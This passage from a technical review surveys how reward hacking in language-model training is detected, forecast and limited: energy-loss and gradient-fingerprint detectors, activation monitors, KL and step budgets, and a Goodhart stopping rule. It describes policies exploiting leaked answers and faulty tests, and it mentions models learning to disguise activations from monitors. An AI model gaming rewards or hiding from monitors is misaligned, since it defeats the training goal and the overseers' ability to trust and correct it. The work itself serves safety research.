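If the values entering are 3, −4 and 2, and the values leaving are 1, −2 and 1, their absolute values sum to 9 and 4, so the energy loss is 9 − 4 = 5. The researchers averaged this loss over the tokens of each response. They trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against learned reward models, on dialogue and on summarisation.

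Energy loss rose gradually throughout training in every case. In dialogue, it rose more for the responses that GPT-4 classed as gamed than for the others. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's classification in 97.5 percent of 200 cases.

Energy loss is hard to use as an alarm because it rises gradually, starting early in training while the policy is still improving. Miao and colleagues associate gaming with an "excessive" increase but give no threshold. They had no gold reward either, but they tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the starting policy's. With the usual training algorithm, this win rate fell markedly late in training. They report no step at which energy loss became excessive, so how far ahead of that fall it would have given a warning can't be calculated. The win-rate and energy-loss curves cover several of the same models, so the researchers could choose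 a threshold on one model and test its timing on the others.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect trouble when energy loss rises. It puts an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[ (ΔE + α)² ] / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the response, ΔE is the energy loss, E[ ] is an average over prompts, and σ is a positive constant. The paper defines α as the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. This is the negative of the average energy loss, so E[ (ΔE + α)² ] is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the energy loss by the same amount for every prompt, neither the variance nor the limit would change. Even when the limit falls, responses might stay just as relevant, because their relevance may already have been well below it. The theory therefore gives little support for an alarm based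 on average energy loss.

The experimental evidence is better. Responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts, by a measure that compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt. When Miao and colleagues added a penalty for changes in energy loss to the reward, the late fall in win rate largely disappeared. On one set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 policy to one trained with a KL penalty in 51 percent of comparisons, and preferred the KL-trained policy in 20 percent. So energy loss probably tracks something harmful, but it becomes a poor warning sign once it is part of the reward, as ensemble variance does.

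### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient shows how a model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, proposed that gamed and honest responses push the weights in different directions, even when the written reasoning looks similar. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick the five layers where activations change most from one layer to the next, and attach a small set of extra weights to each.
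2. Compute the gradient of each response with respect to those extra weights, and compress it to 1,024 numbers. This is the response's fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and label the cluster with more honest responses as honest and the other as gamed.

In the main mathematics test, each problem came with its answer disguised as an identification number. The researchers replaced that number with a wrong answer to see which responses had relied on it. The F1 score for detection, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.67 at step 15, then dropped to 0.16 at step 20, when 92 percent of responses were gamed. The researchers attribute the drop to the clustering method, which tends to produce groups of similar size.

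Gaming was already common at step 5, so what Wang and colleagues describe as early detection is early only compared with the point at which gaming dominates. By the wrong-answer test, about 80 percent of the responses in the honest cluster were honest, compared with 36 percent in the other, so the overall share of gamed responses must have been between about 20 and 64 percent. The fingerprints sorted responses after gaming had begun, and the results show no lead time before hack onset or the peak.

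As an alarm, the method would also flag some responses in a healthy run, even if every one were honest, because it always produces two clusters and labels one of them as gamed. A team would need an additional rule, such as a minimum number of clearly gamed responses among the 16 examples.

The checks may also be too slow to run often. The paper reports an average of 2.8 minutes per response. If that is right, checking 500 responses one after another would take almost a day.

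The method helped repair the policy. Wang and colleagues stopped training before gaming took over and sampled responses with correct final answers. They removed those that the fingerprints marked as gamed and fine-tuned the policy on the rest.

| True accuracy | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint where training stopped | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Continued training on the flawed reward | 5.7% | 16.2% |
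| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the fingerprint selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the flaw | 48.4% | 36.5% |

In mathematics, most of the benefit over continued training came from stopping, which left accuracy at 30.5 percent instead of 5.7 percent. Filtering by fingerprint then added 6.6 points. In programming, filtering mattered more, because fine-tuning on a random selection made the policy worse than the checkpoint it started from. The test sets had 440 and 271 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

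### Early in a response and early in training

Several studies report "early" internal signals of gaming, meaning early within one response. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that estimates the probability of gaming at every token. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of gaming, on ordinary instructions, or on mixtures of the two. The monitor learned to distinguish activations of the version trained only on gaming from those of the version trained only on ordinary instructions.

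In Llama, the estimate was highest near the start of the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on the mixture. A monitor that reads only the first hundred tokens might therefore work on Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

None of this shows when in a training run a warning would first appear. Suppose such a monitor flags a gamed program at token 50 of 500. That leaves 450 tokens in which to interrupt the response, but if the policy comes from step 160 of a run that peaked at step 100, the warning comes 60 steps too late to stop training at the peak. Measuring how many steps before the peak a warning appears would require running the monitor on successive checkpoints.

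Wilhelm and colleagues come closest to this by fine-tuning separate models on mixtures with different shares of gaming examples. The monitor's average estimate generally rose with that share, and it detected gaming fairly well even in models trained on only 5 percent gaming examples. But comparing separate models can't show how the estimate would change during reinforcement learning. The monitor may also have learned differences in style between the two datasets, because its training labels recorded only which version of the model produced each activation.

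Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 transcripts of longer tasks in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming problems with faulty tests. The model hacked successfully in 42 of them. The researchers computed a direction separating moments when the model chose to hack from moments when it declined. On inspection, they noticed that readings along this direction became volatile shortly before the model mentioned or carried out a hack. They suggest that brief spikes may predict hacking better than a high average does.

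They also found that the separate directions for hacking and declining overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones about 0). Both choices tend to come at the end of a stretch of reasoning, just before the model acts. A monitor trained only to separate hacking from ordinary reasoning might therefore raise an alarm when the model is about to decline to hack.

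"Early" is also ambiguous for monitors that read transcripts. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small separate network to classify agents' transcripts. In hacked transcripts, about 54 percent of the weight behind the network's decisions came from the first fifth of the transcript. This suggests that a monitor could flag a hack while the agent is still working, but it doesn't show that a monitor could flag a training run before its peak.

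A warning early in a response can still be useful during training, because a team could discard flagged responses before the policy learns from them. But this would put the monitor under training pressure. For this reason, Meek and colleagues use their monitor only after training, citing earlier work in which models learned to disguise their activations.

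## KL and step budgets set before training

A budget set before training works without a warning sign appearing in time or anyone acting on it. The run ends after a fixed number of steps, or when KL divergence reaches a fixed value, whatever the outputs look like. A KL limit applies to the total distance the policy has moved, so a sudden jump in KL ends the run only if it crosses the limit. Setting the budget is difficult because it requires predicting where gold reward will peak. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments suggest that a rough estimate is often enough, because gold reward changes little around a smooth peak, but not every run has one.

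### Two fitted curves

In the main experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. Gao and colleagues optimised it against proxy reward models of various sizes, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) with no KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, so the gold reward R is the gain over that policy.

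They plotted R against the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward climbs, and b sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. In reinforcement learning, the same a worked for proxy reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies.

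The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the test extended the range from about 6 nats to about 10. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and extended it to the rest. That is a weaker test, because they had chosen the formula after seeing the whole curves.

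Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd. For reinforcement learning, it is a − b − b ln d. The peaks are therefore at

best-of-n sampling: d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b)

reinforcement learning: d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × exp(a/b − 1)

Now let x be the d at which training stops, divided by the d at the peak. Dividing R by its peak value gives the gain captured:

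best-of-n sampling: 1 − (x − 1)²

reinforcement learning: x(1 − ln x)

Both a and b cancel out, so if the formulas hold, the loss from a misplaced budget depends only on the ratio of that budget to the right one.

### The cost of a misplaced budget

KL is the square of d, so a budget at twice the peak KL gives x = √2, or about 1.41.

| KL budget relative to the peak | x | Gain captured, best-of-n | Gain captured, reinforcement learning |
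|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 0.71 | 91% | 95% |
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 1.41 | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 2.00 | 0% | 61% |

A budget that is half or twice the right size keeps most of the gain. Larger errors lose much more of the gain when the budget is too high than when it is too low. In reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the KL where the gain peaks loses 15 percent of the gain, while stopping at four times that KL loses 39 percent. At about 7.4 times that KL, the whole gain is gone. A team that is unsure of the right budget should therefore choose a lower one.

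The same formula gives the share of the gain that remains when the step budget is wrong. Since KL rose roughly with the square of the number of steps, x is roughly the number of steps taken divided by the best number. Training for 20 percent too many steps keeps about 98 percent of the gain, while training for twice the best number keeps only 61 percent.

Overshooting is less of a danger with best-of-n sampling because KL grows slowly with n. If gold reward peaked at 1,000 samples per prompt, stopping at half the KL at that peak would take about 51 samples and keep 91 percent of the gain. Reaching twice the KL at the peak would take about 370,000 samples.

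The position of the peak in reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the constants. Suppose a team estimates that a/b is 3, which puts the peak at a KL of about 55 nats. If b is 10 percent smaller than estimated, a/b is 3.33 and the peak is at about 106 nats, nearly double the team's budget. But stopping at 55 nats would still capture about 96 percent of the gain, because the curve is so flat near the peak.

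A budget also applies to only one reward model. Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model on fresh answers k times during a run. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances d add up across the stages, they got R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k), which makes both the distance to the peak and the gain there k times as large. They expect this formula to break down when k is large, and they didn't test it. It still suggests that a team should set a new budget each time it retrains its reward model.

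### Where the curves stop working

The reinforcement-learning formula overstates the gain from the first small changes to the starting policy, because its slope, a − b − b ln d, goes to infinity as d approaches zero. At 1 percent of the peak KL, it gives 33 percent of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope at the start, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The reinforcement-learning figures for very small budgets are therefore less trustworthy than those near the peak.

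Smooth curves also don't describe abrupt gaming. In the programming runs of Beigi and colleagues, step 200 was about twice as far into training as the peak. If d had grown in proportion to the steps, the formula would leave 61 percent of the gain at that point. The pass rate had actually fallen to about a quarter of its peak, so at most about a quarter of the gain was left, and less if the policy had started above zero. When a policy finds a hole in a set of tests, the loss can be far steeper than any in the table, and a budget slightly beyond the peak can lose much of the gain.

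For a related reason, Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating. They didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they think the formulas may not hold for models that can.

Even in their own experiments, the curves describe averages over many prompts. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples the answer was a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55, so no single budget would suit a prompt like that. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, the correct answer, so a budget tuned to the gold model's peak reflects some of its mistakes.

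### Is a KL penalty the same as stopping early?

A KL penalty is another way to limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues varied its strength with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty made both KL and gold reward level off sooner. They concluded that the penalty's effect on gold reward was similar to that of early stopping, though they had seen evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

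At a given KL, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the penalty made the proxy a worse guide to true performance.

Experiments with image generators contradict the comparison of the KL penalty with early stopping. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw scenes with the right objects, colours and positions, using a reward from an object detector. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of such scenes, rose from 63 to 95 percent, while four automatic measures of image quality on a separate set of prompts stayed essentially unchanged. The researchers tuned the penalty to keep KL small and nearly constant during training. The penalised model took longer to train than an unpenalised one, but it matched its reward and preserved image quality. They therefore describe the penalty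 as "not empirically equivalent to early stopping".

A second comparison used equal training times. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained another kind of image generator on the GenEval reward with and without a penalty. Both versions reached a GenEval score of 0.93 after 3,300 steps, but the penalised one did significantly better on most of the other reward models used to check it. Stopping the unpenalised run sooner might have protected those other scores, but with a lower GenEval score. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced gaming early in training and didn't lower any reward at the end. That is weaker evidence about gold reward, because the policy was trained on several of the scores compared.

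These results may be compatible with the language-model experiments. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL, whereas Liu and colleagues compared them at the same reward. In both settings, a penalty may let a policy get more proxy reward per nat of KL. Most of that extra reward is real progress if the proxy counts objects in an image, but much of it may come from the proxy's errors if the proxy is a learned model of human preferences. Plots of image quality against KL for both kinds of run would test this. The image experiments also measured a narrow skill and checked general quality separately, while the language-model experiments used one gold score for everything.

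With a learned reward model, it is therefore safer to use the KL penalty to enforce a budget than to try to improve the peak. But it is hard to predict from the penalty's strength how far the policy will move. In theory, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and halving the penalty should double its response to a small change in the reward. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the score that a reward model gave to headers, bold text and lists, and trained for 400 steps at three penalty strengths. Halving the penalty from 0.005 to 0.0025 increased the eventual change in formatting by only 23 percent. The runs behaved as though there were an extra hidden penalty of about 0.0065. In a later test, they estimated this hidden penalty at 0.0029 when the score for formatting rose and at zero when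 it fell. A team that wants a KL of 20 nats should measure KL during the run rather than rely on the penalty to produce it.

### Why a budget does not transfer between optimisers

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or damage. Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers sampled from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step.

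Copying a best-of-n KL budget into reinforcement learning would therefore stop training too soon. If the reinforcement-learning peak were at ten times the copied budget, stopping at that budget would give x = 0.32 and capture about 68 percent of the gain. The true figure could be lower, since the formula overestimates the gain at small distances.

A budget set in proxy reward transfers between the two methods somewhat better than one set in KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which makes a budget in those units hard to plan.

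Small changes to one algorithm can shift the right budget too. PPO normally trains a separate value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model that could also predict this value, and used it in both roles. KL was 26 percent lower than in an ordinary PPO run, with comparable scores from a validation reward model. If equal scores mean that both policies were equally far along their curves, a budget from the ordinary run would be 35 percent too high for the new one. By the reinforcement-learning formula, using that budget would reduce the gain by only about 1 percent. This is only a rough estimate because Nikulkov did not locate a peak in either run.

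A KL budget may transfer between policies of different sizes when the reward model stays the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL. A step budget would not have transferred as well, because the larger policy had reached a lower KL after the same number of steps.

### Budgets in direct preference methods

Direct preference methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they still overoptimize. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of answers in the training data, it computes a margin between the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l:

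margin = β × [ ln( p(w) / q(w) ) − ln( p(l) / q(l) ) ]

As in the definition of KL, p is the probability under the trained policy and q is the probability under the starting policy. The loss falls as the margin grows. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from its starting point to reach the same margin, so the choice of β indirectly sets a KL budget.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate served as the gold reward.

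Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. In the runs with wider budgets, the win rate was highest after 25 percent of the data, then declined while KL kept rising. Training on the whole dataset at least once, as is usual, would have continued past the peak in those runs. Each run had only a few saved checkpoints, so the real peaks could have come slightly before or after 25 percent.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. IPO's loss is minimized at a fixed margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones, and IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β.

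The smallest models did worst, reaching high KL and declining almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects the peak, but they kept the reward model fixed while changing the policy. In a direct method, the policy also takes the place of the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model too.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. These data therefore can't show whether a DPO budget at four times the peak KL would keep 61 percent of the gain or none of it.

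The training statistics didn't help find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy in separating preferred from rejected answers had little or no relation to its win rate. Penalizing answer length didn't prevent the decline.

### Predicting a budget from the amount of preference data

A team that wants to set a budget from the formulas of Gao and colleagues needs a and b, and estimating those requires runs with a gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a rule that uses the number of human comparisons instead. They show that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting policy can be no larger than

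σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to any one prompt.

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, and selecting it takes a KL of roughly ln m. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those are relevant. Once the policy has selected the best of them, more KL brings no further gain, because nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers. The recommended KL budget therefore grows with ln(pM).

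The recommended budget grows slowly with the data. With p = 1, ln(pM) is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data only doubles the budget and raises the highest possible gain by about 40 percent.

This formula doesn't settle the budget in practice, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. If p is 0.01 rather than 1, the figure for 300,000 comparisons drops from 12.6 to 8.0. The theory also guarantees that a good method can achieve a gain governed by ln(p√M), which is about half of ln(pM) when p is 1, so the budget is uncertain by roughly a factor of two even when p is known. And the formula levels off where real gold curves fall, so it doesn't measure the harm from overshooting.

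Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and found the n at which best-of-n sampling had the highest gold reward. They repeated the test with tilting, which gives each sampled answer a weight that grows with its proxy reward.

They then fitted the height of the peak with a straight line in √(ln M), which explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation across the ten settings. A line in ln M did nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse. Gao and colleagues had seen hardly any improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whereas the new curve fits from 600 comparisons upwards.

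These good fits are for the height of the peak and don't test the advice about where to stop. The experiments couldn't have tested that advice fully, since best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL of only about 8 nats, well short of 12.6. No policy was trained, and the labels came from the gold model instead of people. Because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, a budget of ln(pM) nats would probably stop it much too early. The rule may be more useful to a team that has already found a good budget for one dataset and wants to estimate how much to increase it after collecting more labels.

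### Forecasting hack onset from smaller runs

Deng and colleagues forecast the number of training steps before half of a policy's outputs are hacks, which a team could use to set a step budget. For each programming problem, their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that an output is correct, a hack, or neither, without training a language model. At each simulated step, it draws outputs for the problems that the training recipe would use, then adjusts the probabilities. Outputs that receive more reward than others on the same problem become more likely, and a successful hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others. SimHack estimates the strength of these effects from real training runs.

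In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the larger model as the forecast. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

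The recipe with a low learning rate makes the average error look slightly better than it should, because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. The researchers count a run that never reaches the threshold as having its onset at the last step, so this recipe probably never led to widespread hacking. The average error over the other seven recipes is 12.9 percent, or about 26 steps for an onset at step 200, with a range of 7.9 to 19.3 percent.

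A cautious budget would use an early estimate of onset instead of the median, such as the step by which only one run in five has reached it. SimHack's forecasts of this step were only slightly more accurate than estimates from five real runs. The average errors were 7.9 percent and 8.3 percent respectively, on a measure that penalises late forecasts more than early ones.

The forecast saves compute if a team wants to compare many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, but each recipe then needs only a short simulation on an ordinary processor. The small runs must use the same pool of problems, and the team needs many outputs from the larger model before training to estimate the starting probabilities. The team also needs a way to label every output as correct, a hack or neither, so SimHack can't forecast a kind of hack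 that nobody has thought to look for.

Onset is also the wrong point to stop at if a team wants to keep the gain. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, even a perfect forecast of onset would have let training continue about 64 steps past the peak in true performance. A team would have to stop some margin before the forecast onset, and SimHack does not estimate how large that margin should be. The simulator also tracks correct outputs, but Deng and colleagues evaluated its timing against onset, not against the peak.

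Postponing the onset of hacking didn't add much true performance either. In real training, widespread hacking took 96.6 percent more steps to begin, on average, with four problem orders chosen using SimHack than with four ordinary orders. Accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, was only 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Replacing or editing the reward model changes the curve, so an old budget may no longer fit. Wang and colleagues tried to forecast the change before training on the new model. Their formula is

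change in a feature ≈ κ × average within-prompt covariance of (feature, new score − old score)

The feature could be length or the number of headers, and κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt, one of 200 tokens and one of 400. The new reward model raises the short answer's score by 0.1 and the long answer's by 0.3. The covariance between length and score change is therefore positive, and the forecast is that answers will get longer.

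The calculation needs about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, scored by both reward models. To test it, the researchers made eight edited reward models and an unedited control, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each from six starting points. They fixed the forecasts before these 54 runs began. The main analysis leaves out two edits that made answers grow out of control, with 48 and 30 percent of answers reaching the length limit. For the other six edits, the forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the starting points agreed, and explained 82 percent of the size of the changes in length and formatting after 200 steps.

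A budget depends more on the gap between proxy and gold reward. The same formula can forecast changes in that gap if a team also has gold scores for the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues used the average of two stronger reward models as the gold reward. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on the gap with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits forecast to be best were mostly the worst.

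A short trial run would have given the same wrong answer, because the ranking at step 25 had also reversed by step 200. The reversal mostly followed how far the policies had moved, and they moved furthest after edits that lowered the score for headers, which they were already using heavily. In new runs that tested this explanation, policies did move further after such edits, but gold reward didn't fall as the distance grew, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

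Three ordinary upgrades, in which a better-trained reward model replaced the old one, did not show the reversal. The forecast ranked them correctly both early and at step 200. However, this is a small sample, and none of the three upgrades lowered the score for headers.

These forecasts can help a team choose between two reward models before paying for a full run, but none of them gives the step or the KL at which gold reward will peak. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking KL during training and recalculating the covariance at a saved checkpoint, because the policy's incentives change as the policy does. After one of the cuts, the incentive at step 400 was about twice its original size under a strong KL penalty and had changed direction under a weaker one.

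## A stopping rule with a guarantee in small decision problems

KL and step budgets rely on curves fitted to earlier runs, so they carry no guarantee for the next one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. It needs only a limit on how far the proxy reward can be from the true one, with no warning signal or gold reward during training. True reward never fell under the rule in their tests, but in some environments its caution lost more than 40 percent of the reward on average. The test problems were also tiny, with about a thousand states at most.

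### Policies as points in a polytope

The rule applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, an agent is in one of a fixed set of states. It takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

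η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t)

The policy's expected reward is then a simple weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

This lets us describe the problem geometrically, with each policy as a point that has one coordinate per state-action pair and each reward function as an arrow. A policy gets more reward the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Together, the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

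Part of a reward arrow may point out of the polytope's dimensions, where no policy can go. That part doesn't affect which policies are better, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projecting the arrow onto the polytope's dimensions, which they write as MR. The distance between the true reward R₀ and the proxy R₁ is the angle θ between their projections:

cos θ = (MR₀ · MR₁) / (‖MR₀‖ × ‖MR₁‖)

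At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

### Why true reward turns down

Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, no constraint blocks that direction, so the policy moves straight along the proxy's arrow. If θ is below 90°, true reward rises too.

Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises proxy reward fastest, and that direction may lower true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy reward's original direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to answers drifting away from the reward model's training data. In the geometric account,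 true reward can fall without any such drift, because the policy runs out of changes that raise both rewards.

In an invented example, a delivery robot takes the short route with probability x and leaves the parcel on the doorstep with probability y on each trip, so each policy is a point in a square. The full occupancy measure has four coordinates, but two of them determine the others. The proxy rewards speed, at 0.8 per unit of x and 0.6 per unit of y, so its arrow has length 1. The robot starts at x = 0.6 and y = 0.1.

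Customers might value the short route at 0.96 and mildly dislike doorstep deliveries, at −0.28. Or they might value only doorstep deliveries, at 1. Both of these possible true rewards are 53° from the proxy, on opposite sides of it.

| Point in training | x | y | Proxy gain | True gain if customers dislike doorstep deliveries | True gain if they care only about doorstep deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
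| Start | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side of the square | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Corner | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Once x reaches 1, the robot can earn more proxy reward only by raising y. If customers dislike doorstep deliveries, the gain peaks at the side of the square, and training on to the corner leaves 44 percent of it. The peak is at the corner if they care only about doorstep deliveries. The proxy reward is the same in both cases, so the team can't use it to tell which one they are in.

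### The stopping condition and the regret bound

The rule tracks how much proxy reward each step earns per unit of distance moved in the polytope. By Corollary 1 of the paper, training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[ J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ) ] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖

Here J₁ is expected proxy reward, and θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The team explains in a blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, that the condition is equivalent to α + θ > 90°, where α is the angle between the policy's next move and the proxy's direction. If the condition holds, the next step would lower expected reward under at least one reward function within θ of the proxy; otherwise, it can't lower expected reward under any of them.

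With θ at 53°, the robot's threshold is sin 53°, or 0.8. The first leg earns 1 unit of proxy reward per unit of distance, so training continues. The second leg would earn only 0.6, so the rule stops the robot at the side of the square. With a bound of 30°, the threshold would be 0.5, and the robot would go on to the corner. Going on is safe if the bound is right, because no reward within 30° of this proxy penalises doorstep deliveries. If the true angle is 53°, the robot could lose more than half its gain. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that setting the bound too low can lose all the protection.

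They also claim that the rule finds the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward, provided that the left-hand side of the condition never increases. This holds for the robot but not in general. In three or more dimensions, the next step might lower a possible true reward that has risen a lot while raising the one that has risen least. The rule would then stop even though continuing would improve the worst case. The guarantee that true reward doesn't fall before the stop still holds. The published pseudocode also has the inequality backwards, so it would normally stop before the first step.

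A separate result limits the regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible policy π*. If both rewards have length 1 and steepest ascent goes from π₀ to πₙ, then

J₀(π*) − J₀(πₙ) ≤ diameter of the polytope − ‖ηₙ − η₀‖ × cos(θ)

The diameter is the most that any two policies could differ in true reward, and the last term is the gain already made. For the robot stopped at the side of the square, the bound is 1.41 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 1.11. The bound is loose, since the actual regret is 0.11 if customers dislike doorstep deliveries and 0.60 if they care only about them. The proof also assumes that true reward rises by at least cos θ per unit of distance, which may not be true after a turn, so the bound is guaranteed only for runs that stop at their first turn.

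### Tests on 30,400 cases

Karwowski and colleagues tested four kinds of environment: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and environments with random transitions. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in ten proportions to make proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. For each proxy they computed policies at 27 levels of optimisation, so the peak in these experiments is a level of optimisation, not a training step.

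True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. That share depends on the mix of proxies and includes even very small falls. In several follow-up experiments on random environments, the fall averaged less than 3 percent of the difference between the worst and best policies, including cases with no fall. Proxies at larger angles tended to have larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states made no clear difference.

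With the rule in place, true reward never fell. The theorem predicts this, and the researchers had generated both rewards, so they could give the rule the exact angle. The result is therefore more a check on the implementation than independent evidence for the rule. Numerical errors also left 320 cases without a result. The table shows how much true reward was lost by stopping early, using one of the paper's two ways of varying optimisation. The other gave nearly the same figures.

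| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Ordinary grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

Some individual losses were negative, down to −62 percent, which means stopping early did better than the comparison policy. The comparison policy must therefore be the fully optimised one, since no stopping point on a path can beat that path's peak. Losses measured against the peak would be at least as large.

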